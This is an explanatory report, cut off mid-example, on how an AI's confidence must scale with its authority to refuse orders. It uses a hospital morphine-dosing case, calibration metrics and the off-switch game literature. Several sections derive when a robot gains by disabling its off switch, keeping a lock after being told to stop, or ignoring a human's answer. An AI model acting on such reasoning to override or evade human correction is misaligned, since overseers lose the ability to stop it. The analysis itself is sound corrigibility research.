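# How calibration requirements scale with an AI's authority to refuse commands

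## What is authority to refuse, and what is calibration?

An AI system has authority to refuse when it can do something other than carry out a human's command and its operators permit this. The usual precedent is the guide dog, which is trained not to step into the road on its handler's order if a car is coming. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that artificial teammates need the same ability. To refuse well, an AI must judge how likely the human is to be mistaken, and that judgment should be calibrated. An AI is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims it makes with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time. Poor calibration can lead to wrong refusals, which do more harm the more authority the AI has.

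A hospital pharmacy uses an AI to check and prepare medication. A physician orders 20 milligrams of morphine for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, when the usual dose at that weight is about 2 milligrams. The physician may have meant "2.0" and the decimal point got lost. Or the child may have built up a tolerance after months of taking opioids and need the larger dose. In that case, the physician knows the history, but it is missing from the record. The AI cannot be certain which explanation is right.

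The case is invented, but tenfold errors do happen in hospitals. In *Tenfold medication errors*, Doherty and Donnell (2012) reviewed five years of voluntary incident reports at one children's hospital and found 252 such errors, 22 of which harmed the patient. Morphine was the drug most often involved, and misplaced decimal points and confusion over zeroes were frequent causes. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a case in a neonatal intensive care unit where a physician prescribed a norepinephrine infusion at 0.03 millilitres an hour, but the pump was programmed at 0.3 and delivered the drug at that rate.

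### Four levels of authority

The AI could refuse the morphine order in four ways, ranked here by what the human can still do afterwards. This ranking is a working classification introduced in this report, not a published standard.

At the lowest level of authority, the AI pauses and asks the physician or pharmacist whether the dose should be 20 milligrams or 2. The human keeps every option, and if the answer is 20, the AI prepares 20. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this arrangement on 213 past prescriptions, with a language model raising alerts and two junior pharmacists deciding what to do about them. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 sound ones. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the false alarms, accepted the other 5, and wrongly dismissed one real problem.

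Asking leaves the decision with the human but still affects the human's judgement. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that pharmacists with a language model as a co-pilot were more accurate on every kind of prescribing problem except inappropriate dosing, the kind at issue here, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%.

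One level up, the AI declines to prepare the syringe and tells the pharmacist so. The pharmacist can still draw up 20 milligrams by hand, so the humans lose only the AI's labour and a few minutes.

Blocking removes that option. The AI locks the order throughout the hospital's system, which keeps the drug cabinet shut, so nobody can dispense the dose until the lock is lifted. Whoever is in charge of the AI can order it to lift the lock, and at this level it obeys. But the physician at the bedside may not be that person, and the child has to wait for the dose until the lock is lifted.

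Hospital software already has simple versions of these two extremes, helpfulness and obstruction. A soft stop, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines it, usually requires only that the user acknowledge a warning before going on. A hard stop prevents the user from going on at all, or first demands a significant step, such as a call to a pharmacist. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert just short of a hard stop. The alert targeted a dangerous pairing of the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, and clinicians could override it only through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. In the trial of 1,981 clinicians, 57.2% of alerts in the intervention group led to the desired response, compared with 13.5% under the hospitals'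 existing practice. The review board nevertheless ended the trial early because four patients had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial. Making the alert hard to override increased compliance, but it also delayed treatment when the alert was wrong.

At the highest level of authority to refuse, the AI continues an action after humans order it to stop. A lock counts as an action, so the AI can keep one in place after the head pharmacist has ordered it to end. Humans can then do only what doesn't need the AI's cooperation, such as cutting its power or fetching morphine from another hospital.

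Mirsky's scale instead ranks agents from L0 to L5 by how independently they work, and attaches a form of disobedience to each level above the first. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at L2, an agent that takes control from a human for a limited time is at L3, and one that breaks the constraints on its own operation is at L4. But an agent with little independence can still have a lot of authority to refuse. A pharmacy AI with a single narrow task would rank low on Mirsky's scale, yet it could control a lock that nobody else can open.

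In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) instead sort refusals by their reasons. They argue that a user should be able to override a refusal that protects only the user, or one that rests on law or ethics, but not one that protects other people nearby. The physician who orders the morphine is not the patient who would receive it, so a refusal to give the overdose seems to be one that no user may override. But this assumes the dose is known to be dangerous, and the AI has only a probability that it is. Slavkovik and colleagues also accept that machines are sometimes wrong and that people should have "the last word" in at least some situations. The AI therefore needs a way to decide from that probability whether to refuse.

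### Expected utility and assistance games

The standard connection is expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the AI puts the chance that the morphine order is a slip at 30%. Count obeying as zero, a refusal that averts an overdose as +100, and a refusal that delays a dose the child needs as −20. Refusing then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, and beats obeying. Now let the refusal be a block, so that a child in pain waits an hour and not a few minutes, and let the cost of a wrong refusal rise to 60. The sum becomes 30 − 42 = −12, and obeying is better. The AI believes exactly what it believed before. (The numbers are only for illustration, and they hold the benefit of a rightful refusal fixed.)

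This leaves open whose utility the AI should count and how the AI could know what it is. In an assistance game, an agent tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced the idea as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that starts with only a probability distribution over what it might be. Both receive the human's reward, so the robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by teaching it.

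Their example is a robot that makes office supplies. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the human's relative preference for paperclips is an unknown number θ between 0 and 1. Once the robot has learned what it can, it acts on its average estimate of θ. The 90 paperclips are worth 90θ to the human and the mixture is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot should make only paperclips if its estimate exceeds 5/9, and only staples if it falls below 4/9. Between those values, it should make 50 of each. The same reasoning applies to the morphine order, which is strong evidence that the physician wants 20 milligrams, though weaker than it would be if nobody ever misplaced a decimal point. The off-switch game, in which a robot may act, switch itself off or let a human decide, applies this reasoning to deference.

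### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Both calculations use a probability as input, and a set of probabilities can be good in more than one way. In a hypothetical set of 20 unusual orders, 8 later prove mistaken and 12 prove sound. Three forecasters each state the probability that each order is mistaken.

The first, a calibrated system, gives ten of the orders a 0.1 probability of being mistaken and the other ten 0.7. One order in the low group and seven in the high group prove mistaken, matching the stated probabilities. The second, an inflated system, sorts the orders into the same two groups but adds 0.2 to every probability, so it states 0.3 and 0.9. The third knows only the base rate, the overall share of mistaken orders, and states 0.4 every time.

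Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct after each probability is converted to a yes or a no. If any probability above 0.5 counts as "mistaken", the calibrated and inflated systems each get nine of the low group and seven of the high group right, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The base-rate forecaster passes every order, so it is right 12 times out of 20 and catches none of the mistaken ones.

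Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The calculation puts predictions with similar probabilities into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through it by hand. For the calibrated system, both gaps are zero. For the inflated system, they are 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the orders, so the ECE is 0.2.

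When the sample is small, ECE is sensitive to the number of bins. In Pavlovic's example, nine predictions in five bins give an ECE of 0.104. Dividing the same nine predictions among ten bins raises it to 0.176 or more, depending on where a borderline case falls.

Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate mistaken orders from sound ones, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen mistaken order has a higher probability than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. The example has 8 × 12 = 96 such pairs. The calibrated system ranks 63 of them correctly and ties on 30, which gives (63 + 15) / 96, or about 0.81. Adding 0.2 to every probability changes no ranking, so the inflated system also gets 0.81. The base-rate forecaster ties on every pair and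 gets 0.5, which is chance level.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability that an order is mistaken and the outcome, which is 1 for a mistaken order and 0 for a sound one. Lower scores are better. In the calibrated system's low group, nine sound orders contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and one mistaken order contributes 0.9² = 0.81, totaling 0.90. In the high group, seven mistaken orders contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and three sound orders contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, totaling 2.10. The score across all 20 orders is (0.90 + 2.10) / 20 = 0.15.

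| Forecaster | States | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated system | 0.1 or 0.7 | 80% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Inflated system | 0.3 or 0.9 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Base-rate forecaster | always 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The inflated system matches the calibrated one on accuracy and discrimination, but it would be the worse one to trust with authority to refuse. Suppose the hospital lets the AI refuse whenever it is at least 85% sure that an order is wrong. The inflated system refuses ten orders, three of which are sound. The calibrated system refuses none, which is correct under the hospital's rule because only seven in ten of the orders it most suspects are actually wrong.

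Real models can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a logistic regression model for chronic kidney disease had an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 test patients and an accuracy of only 77%. It ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it, but its probabilities were so high that it classified 14 of the 23 patients without the disease as having it.

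The base-rate forecaster fails in the opposite way. Its calibration is perfect, and it is useless for deciding which order to refuse: any cutoff below 0.4 makes it refuse all twenty, and any cutoff above 0.4 makes it refuse none. On finite samples such a forecaster can even look better than an honest and informed one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, take events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always states 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. One who states each true probability exactly has a measured ECE of at least 1/3, because nearly every prediction is unique and gets compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. (Binning softens this, but the constant forecast still never does worse than the varied forecasts it averages.)

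The Brier score does not have this flaw. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) notes that it rewards both reliability and sharpness, meaning predictions that move away from the base rate. Because the score combines the two, it can hide which one is missing. In the table, the inflated system beats the base-rate forecaster, 0.19 to 0.24, although it is the only one of the three with any calibration error. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) recommends measuring the two properties separately for this reason.

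Calibration also depends on the mix of cases a forecaster sees. In the prescription study, 62 of the model's 77 alerts were correct, so a stated confidence of 80% in each alert would have been about right. But 29% of the prescriptions in the study were inappropriate. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% had been, about 35% of the alerts would have been correct, and a stated confidence of 80% would have been far too high.

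An overstatement of that size is tolerable in an AI that only asks questions. It leads to many needless questions, but a pharmacist reviews each alert before anything happens to the patient. When an AI keeps a lock in place despite an order to stop, no one does that review. What must be true of an AI's confidence as its authority grows from asking to declining, to blocking, to continuing after a human has told it to stop?

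## When should a helpful AI act against a human's order?

The question is most pressing at the highest level of authority, where a machine can carry on after a human tries to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) reduces it to one choice by a robot and one by a human. The robot is considering an act, such as giving a drug or booking a hotel room. The human can press the robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to do so, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The paper examines whether a robot still has that reason in an assistance game, where it serves a human utility that it does not fully know.

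### The off-switch game

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the act and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Let U stand for what the act is worth to the human, compared with nothing happening. U is negative if the act would do harm. The robot and the human receive the same payoff:

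| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Waiting is deference, since it leaves the final decision to the human. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better of the other two moves:

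Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act worth U. The robot should wait if Δ is positive.

Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected utility is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits and a coin flip controls the off switch, the act happens only half the time, so the expected utility falls to 1 and the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that whenever the switch trips independently of the act's utility, U, waiting can never beat the better of acting at once and shutting down. The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's choice depends on U.

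### Deferring to a human who never errs

Suppose the human allows the act whenever it is harmless and presses the switch whenever it is harmful. In the example, waiting then yields 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The expected utility of waiting is therefore 6, three times what the robot gets by acting at once.

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper generalises this, and the proof takes a few lines. If U is positive, the human lets the robot go ahead, so waiting yields U. That equals what acting yields and exceeds what switching off yields. If U is negative, the human presses the switch, so waiting yields 0, which equals the payoff from switching off and exceeds the payoff from acting. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative whatever U turns out to be, and so it is at least as good on average. If the robot gives any probability to the act being good and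 any to its being bad, waiting is strictly better than both. The size of the advantage is

Δ = min(P(U > 0) × average gain if good, P(U < 0) × average loss if bad)

In the example, that is the smaller of 6 and 4, so Δ is 4, the difference between waiting (6) and acting (2).

The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the advantage of waiting shrinks as confidence grows. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a hotel-booking example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob thinks an expensive room is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to its user, Alice, with every value equally likely. The expected utility is 10 if Rob books at once and 18 if it asks first. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the room. Booking at once then has an expected utility of 40 and asking first 40.5, so Rob should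 still ask, but the advantage has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Theorem 1 resembles an older result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the act that looked best beforehand, or switch to one that now looks better. Its expected utility after each possible finding is therefore at least what the original act would give, and the same is true of the average over all possible findings. The information has positive value only if some finding would change the agent's choice.

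In the off-switch game, the human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative. The robot can therefore learn from "stop" that it should not take an action it would have taken, or from "go ahead" that it should act when it would have switched itself off.

A robot that is already certain expects to learn nothing by waiting for a human, so waiting is no better than doing what it thinks right, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns the human's utility from observed choices. They prove that, in their model, a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. They conclude that designers should not build robots that estimate human preferences with a single number and no measure of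 uncertainty. Such a robot in effect treats every estimate as certain, whether or not the data support it.

### Humans who make mistakes

A robot cannot always assume that the human is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Putting a large off switch within the toddler's reach would be reckless, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and whether the toddler presses the switch has little to do with how well the car is driving. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

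To model milder cases, they assume a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the human lets an act go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 5, the human lets through 45% of acts worth −1, but only 12% of acts worth −10 and about 0.2% of acts worth −30. As β approaches zero, the human becomes perfectly rational. As it grows very large, the human's choice becomes a coin flip.

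Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The human corrects the robot by pressing the switch when the robot expects the act to be good, or by letting the act go ahead when the robot expects it to be bad. If corrections happened at random, the robot would expect to lose |μ|, the size of the mean, with each one, so the expected loss from corrections would be |μ| × P(correction).

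The other term measures how far the corrections are from random. π′ is the human's responsiveness, meaning how much the probability of approval rises when the act is worth slightly more. Multiplying average responsiveness by the variance gives the covariance between the act's worth and the human's approval. The covariance is large if the human tends to approve good acts and stop bad ones, and if the robot is unsure which kind it faces. It is small if the human almost always presses the switch, because the human's decision then depends little on what the act is worth.

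The formula follows from the fact that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The expected utility of waiting is the average of π × U, so it equals μ times the average of π, plus the covariance of π and U. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act and get μ. Subtracting μ leaves the covariance minus μ times the probability that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off and get 0, so the difference is the covariance minus |μ| times the probability that the human lets the act go ahead. The normal distribution is needed only to rewrite the covariance as σ² × E[π′].

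The table below, worked out here from Theorem 2, shows the two terms pulling against each other. In every row, the robot expects the act to be worth 10. The human perceives U with some random error and presses the switch if the perceived value is negative. (The error follows a normal distribution, which makes the sums exact. The theorem allows this as well as the formula with β.)

| Standard deviation of robot's belief | Standard deviation of human's error | Variance × responsiveness | Mean × chance of correction | Δ |
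|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6.88 | 3.14 | +3.74 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.56 | 4.61 | −3.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 4.60 | −4.59 |

The bottom row describes the toddler in the car. The robot is nearly certain and the human's choice is nearly random, so deferring loses almost half of the trip's value. In the third row, the human is as competent as in the first, but the robot still does better by acting. It believes the act is worth 10, give or take 2, so it sees practically no chance that the act is harmful and expects almost every press of the switch to be a mistake. The robot may be right, or it may be far too certain, but the formula takes its stated uncertainty as given either way.

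A designer could make the robot defer more by inflating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a simulation that this also makes the robot less useful.

### How confident must the robot be?

Theorem 2 assumes normally distributed beliefs and gives its answer in utility points. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution. In its model, the robot needs five quantities: the probability that the act is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, the probability that the human decides correctly when the act is good, and the same probability when it is not.

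Their main theorem uses the probability that the human rightly stops a bad act, but the proof has the probability that the human wrongly approves it in its place. The condition below is therefore derived directly from the payoffs.

Acting at once yields U whatever the human would have said. Waiting yields U if the human says "go ahead" and 0 if the human says "stop". The two moves differ only when the human would say "stop", so

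E[U] − E[π(U) × U] = P(stop) × E[U | stop]

where E[U | stop] is what the robot expects the act to be worth given that the human says "stop". Acting over the human's head therefore beats waiting exactly when the act would still look good after the robot had heard the human say "stop" and counted it as evidence.

In the game, the robot decides whether to bypass the switch before anyone reaches for it, while an AI that is ordered to stop decides whether to obey after receiving the order. Both decisions depend on the same quantity, so a robot that would be wrong to ignore the order would also be wrong to disable the switch beforehand.

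To turn this into a required confidence, let p be the probability that the act is good before the robot hears any order. A good act gains G and a bad one loses L. Acting beats waiting if

p × P(stop | good) × G > (1 − p) × P(stop | bad) × L

The left side is what the robot gains by ignoring mistaken stop orders, and the right side is what it loses by ignoring sound ones. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) > [P(stop | bad) / P(stop | good)] × [L / G]

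The left side is now the odds that the act is good, so a probability of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The first bracket on the right measures the strength of the order as evidence, which is how many times more likely the human is to say "stop" to a bad act than to a good one. The second is the loss ratio, K, which is the harm of a wrongful refusal divided by the benefit of a rightful one, both measured against obeying. Acting must also be better than switching off, which is always true if the condition holds and the human is at least as likely to stop a bad act as a good one.

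In the example with +10 and −10, the loss ratio is 1 and the odds are 1.5. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability r, whether the act is good or bad. A "stop" is then r/(1 − r) times as likely if the act is bad as if it is good. That ratio equals 1.5 when r is 0.6, so the robot does better by acting than by deferring if the human is right less than 60% of the time. The payoffs give the same threshold. Waiting is worth 0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10, or 10r − 4. That is 6 with a perfect human, 5 at r = 0.9, and 2 at r = 0.6, the same as acting at once. Always acting is also right 60% of the time, so with equal stakes the robot should defer to anyone more reliable than its own best guess.

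### Confidence before and after the order

The robot has confidence p that refusing is right before the order, and updates this to a final confidence q after counting the order as evidence. Compared with obeying, refusing has an expected gain of q × G and an expected loss of (1 − q) × L, so it has higher expected utility when q exceeds K/(1 + K), where K = L/G. This cutoff, called the refusal threshold, depends only on the stakes because q already accounts for the human's reliability.

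The following figures, worked out here from the odds condition, show how the two kinds of confidence differ:

| Human is right | Loss ratio K | Odds needed before the order | Confidence needed before the order | Final confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 990 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
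| 90% | 100 | 900 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

In the second row, the required confidence of 90% before the order falls to 50% after it. If a well-calibrated robot is 90% confident that its act is good on each of 1,000 occasions, the act is good on 900 of them and bad on 100. A human who is right 90% of the time wrongly stops 90 of the 900 good acts and rightly stops 90 of the 100 bad ones. The robot therefore receives 180 stop orders, half of them mistaken, so after each one it should be 50% confident that the act is good. If the stakes are equal, refusing and obeying are then equally good.

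A rule that an AI may refuse only when it is "90% sure" means little until the operator specifies whether this is the AI's confidence before or after it accounts for the human's order. Suppose the stakes are equal and the order divides the AI's odds of being right by nine. Requiring 90% confidence after the order would be much too strict, because the AI would need odds of 81 to 1 before the order, or about 98.8%. If the AI instead compares its confidence before the order with the 50% cutoff, which is meant for confidence after the order, it ignores the order. It would then continue with an act it was 60% sure of, even though the order should have cut its confidence to about 14%.

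In the bottom two rows of the table, the robot needs nearly the same confidence before the order, but for different reasons. In one, the human is very reliable, so the order removes most of the robot's confidence. In the other, the human is less reliable, but a wrongful refusal does a hundred times as much harm as a rightful one does good, so the robot must be 99% confident after hearing the order.

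In the morphine example, the refusal threshold rises with the AI's authority. With the utilities used earlier, the loss ratio is 20/100 = 0.2 if the AI declines and 60/100 = 0.6 if it blocks, so the thresholds are about 17% and 37.5%. The AI had already read the physician's order when it estimated a 30% chance of a slip, so that was its final confidence. Because 30% lies between the two thresholds, declining was worthwhile but blocking was not.

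Suppose further evidence raises the AI's confidence to 80% and it locks the order. The head pharmacist then tells it to lift the lock. If the pharmacist is right in 90% of such disputes, whether or not the dose is correct, the AI's odds fall from 4 to 4/9 and its confidence falls to 31%. This is below the required 37.5%, so the AI should lift the lock. Even with the same stakes, the AI would have needed to be at least 84% confident before the pharmacist spoke to justify keeping the lock. A mistaken lock probably does more harm if it continues against an order, which would raise the requirement further.

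### Which mistakes the human makes

So far, the human has been equally reliable at judging good acts and bad ones. The odds condition treats stopping a good act and allowing a bad one as separate errors, because they have different effects on how strongly a stop order indicates that an act is bad. Two supervisors who each see as many good acts as bad ones can be almost equally accurate but make these errors at different rates. A cautious supervisor who stops every bad act and half of the good ones is right 75% of the time. A permissive supervisor who stops half of the bad acts and 1% of the good ones is right 74.5% of the time.

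Suppose a cautious supervisor is twice as likely to say "stop" when an act is bad as when it is good, and a permissive supervisor is fifty times as likely. If wrongly acting and wrongly stopping are equally bad, the robot may act against the cautious supervisor if it was more than 67% confident, before hearing the order, that the act was good. It needs more than 98% confidence to act against the permissive one. The robot should therefore take a stop order much more seriously from someone who rarely gives one, even if that person also misses many harmful acts.

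Wängberg and colleagues model an error-prone human as someone who sometimes tries to maximise utility and sometimes tries to minimise it. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody behaves like this. That is a fair point about psychology, but it affects the arithmetic less than it might seem to, because when there are only two options, a human who errs has chosen the worse one, whatever the reason. The model can still be inaccurate if people make fewer errors when more is at stake.

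Suppose that good acts gain either 1 or 19, equally often, and bad acts lose either 1 or 19, equally often. The human decides wrongly in 20% of cases, always on acts with a stake of 1. Every good act that the human stops is therefore worth only 1, while the bad acts that the human stops include all the ones that lose 19 and have an average loss of 12.25. This makes the loss ratio 12.25, so the robot needs odds of 4 × 12.25 = 49, or 98% confidence. Using the average gain and average loss across all acts, which are both 10, would wrongly give a loss ratio of 1 and a required confidence of 80%.

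This calculation, also done for this report, qualifies the claim by Wängberg and colleagues that their five quantities are enough. They are enough if the human's errors are unrelated to the size of the stakes. But if the human is more careful when the stakes are high, as in the model with β, relying on the averages makes the robot too ready to refuse.

### Does the robot have reason to listen?

Neth raises two objections to the idea that uncertainty will make robots defer. One is that a robot may not value information. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Some decision theories, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show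 that the theorem also fails, at least under the decision theories they consider plausible, for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

An agent that maximises expected utility may still doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that such doubt can make it rational to reject free and relevant information. He expects advanced AI systems to have some of this doubt, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

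If a robot is already confident that an act is good, even a small chance of misunderstanding the human can make it better to act without listening. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an act is worth +10 and thinks that the act is otherwise worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 9.8. Listening to a human who never errs and then deciding for itself is worth 9.9 if the robot always interprets the answer correctly. But if it has more than a 1% chance of mistaking "stop" for "go ahead", or the reverse, listening is worth less than acting at once.

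Theorem 1 still holds despite this objection, as long as the human's decision takes effect directly. In the payoff table, pressing the switch turns the robot off, and the robot does not have to update on anything. If the human never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U. Any decision rule that accepts a guaranteed improvement will therefore choose to wait, including rules that give extra weight to the worst case. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the objection depends on how one understands the game, because aversion to information matters if the robot hears the human's preference and then makes its own choice. This is a reason to build a switch that cuts the power rather than one that sends the robot a message, since a message the robot must interpret also exposes the human to the robot's errors.

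Neth's other objection is harder to answer. The human's signal may be misleading because the channel is noisy or because people lie, sometimes to themselves. In the earlier hotel example, Rob thinks the room is worth between −10 and 90. If the chance that Alice's answer is the reverse of what she wants is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

The odds condition gives the same figure. Rob is 90% confident that Alice wants the room, so the odds are 9 to 1. A room she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want is worth −5, so the loss ratio is 1/9. Deference fails once "stop" is less than 81 times as likely when Alice doesn't want the room as when she does, which happens when the error rate exceeds 1 in 82.

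At an error rate of 2%, a rejection would leave Rob only about 16% confident that Alice wants the room. The possible gain from booking is so much larger than the possible loss that booking has the higher expected utility whenever his confidence is above 10%, so he would override Alice even though he believes she is probably right.

The example also separates deferring from learning, which are easy to confuse in the original game. A robot that defers must accept the human's answer, while one that listens still makes its own choice. If the listening robot updates properly, it can never expect to do worse than one that acts at once. At an error rate of 2%, listening is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book regardless of what Alice said. Deferring is worth slightly less. A robot that asks a human but keeps the right to ignore the answer is therefore not deferring, even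 if it looks the same to the human until they first disagree.

Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable prior beliefs can rationally ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If humans can err, designers must instead give the robot the right prior beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. Misleading signals may be rare, but even rare failures could be serious. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough in such a plan will carry it out without asking.

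The odds condition supports Neth here. If the human has any chance of erring, the robot stops deferring at some level of confidence short of certainty. Deference is therefore guaranteed only if the human never errs or there is a limit on how confident the robot can become. Otherwise, whether the robot defers at the right times depends on how accurate its probabilities are, including its estimate of how often the human errs.

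### When the robot can learn from other sources

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a further limitation of their game, in which the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops the same worry. An AI may accept that humans know something about its goal that it does not, but still find it better to learn this by observing them than to let them shut it down.

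A helpful AI can have an incentive to act against a fallible human's order, but not a perfect human's, because obeying a perfect human always gets the best outcome. This assumes that the perfect human has all the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives a case where a robot does better by not deferring to a rational human who lacks some of them.

Suppose again that an act is worth +10 or −10, the robot is 60% confident that it is good, and the human is right 90% of the time. Deferring to the human is worth 5 on average. If the robot could instead judge the act correctly 95% of the time by studying records of the human's past choices, following the records would be worth 10 × 0.95 − 4 = 5.5. The robot would therefore follow the records rather than the human.

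The robot would also gain nothing by consulting the human in addition to the records, if the two sources err independently, because the human's decision would not change what the robot does. When the records favour the act, the odds that it is good rise from 1.5 to 28.5. A stop order cuts them to about 3.2, and the robot still acts. When the records count against the act, the odds fall to about 0.08. The human's approval raises them only to 0.7, and the robot still switches itself off.

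The robot estimates that the human is better off by half a point, assuming the records are 95% reliable. If they are only 80% reliable, following them is worth 4 points, and the human would have been better off with a robot that deferred.

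## What if the AI knows something the human does not, or asking is costly?

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the act is worth and the robot has to guess. In most real cases, each knows something the other doesn't. A physician who orders 20 milligrams of morphine for a child may know that the child has built up a tolerance, while the pharmacy AI may know that another ward gave the child a dose an hour ago. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* models this situation by letting the human and the AI each see part of the facts. The moves and the shared payoff are the same as in the original game. Even when the human reasons perfectly from what she sees, the AI can get a higher payoff for both of them by acting without deferring to her.

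### The File Deletion Game

A user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has written code that works only on 1.0 (legacy code) or only on 2.0 (modern code), also with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Modern code crashes a 1.0 machine, while legacy code fails harmlessly on a 2.0 machine. Not running the code is worth 0.

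| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A user on version 1.0 faces +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she stops the code. A user on version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she lets it run. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user on version 1.0 sometimes stops legacy code that would have worked, but stopping is the right choice given what she can see.

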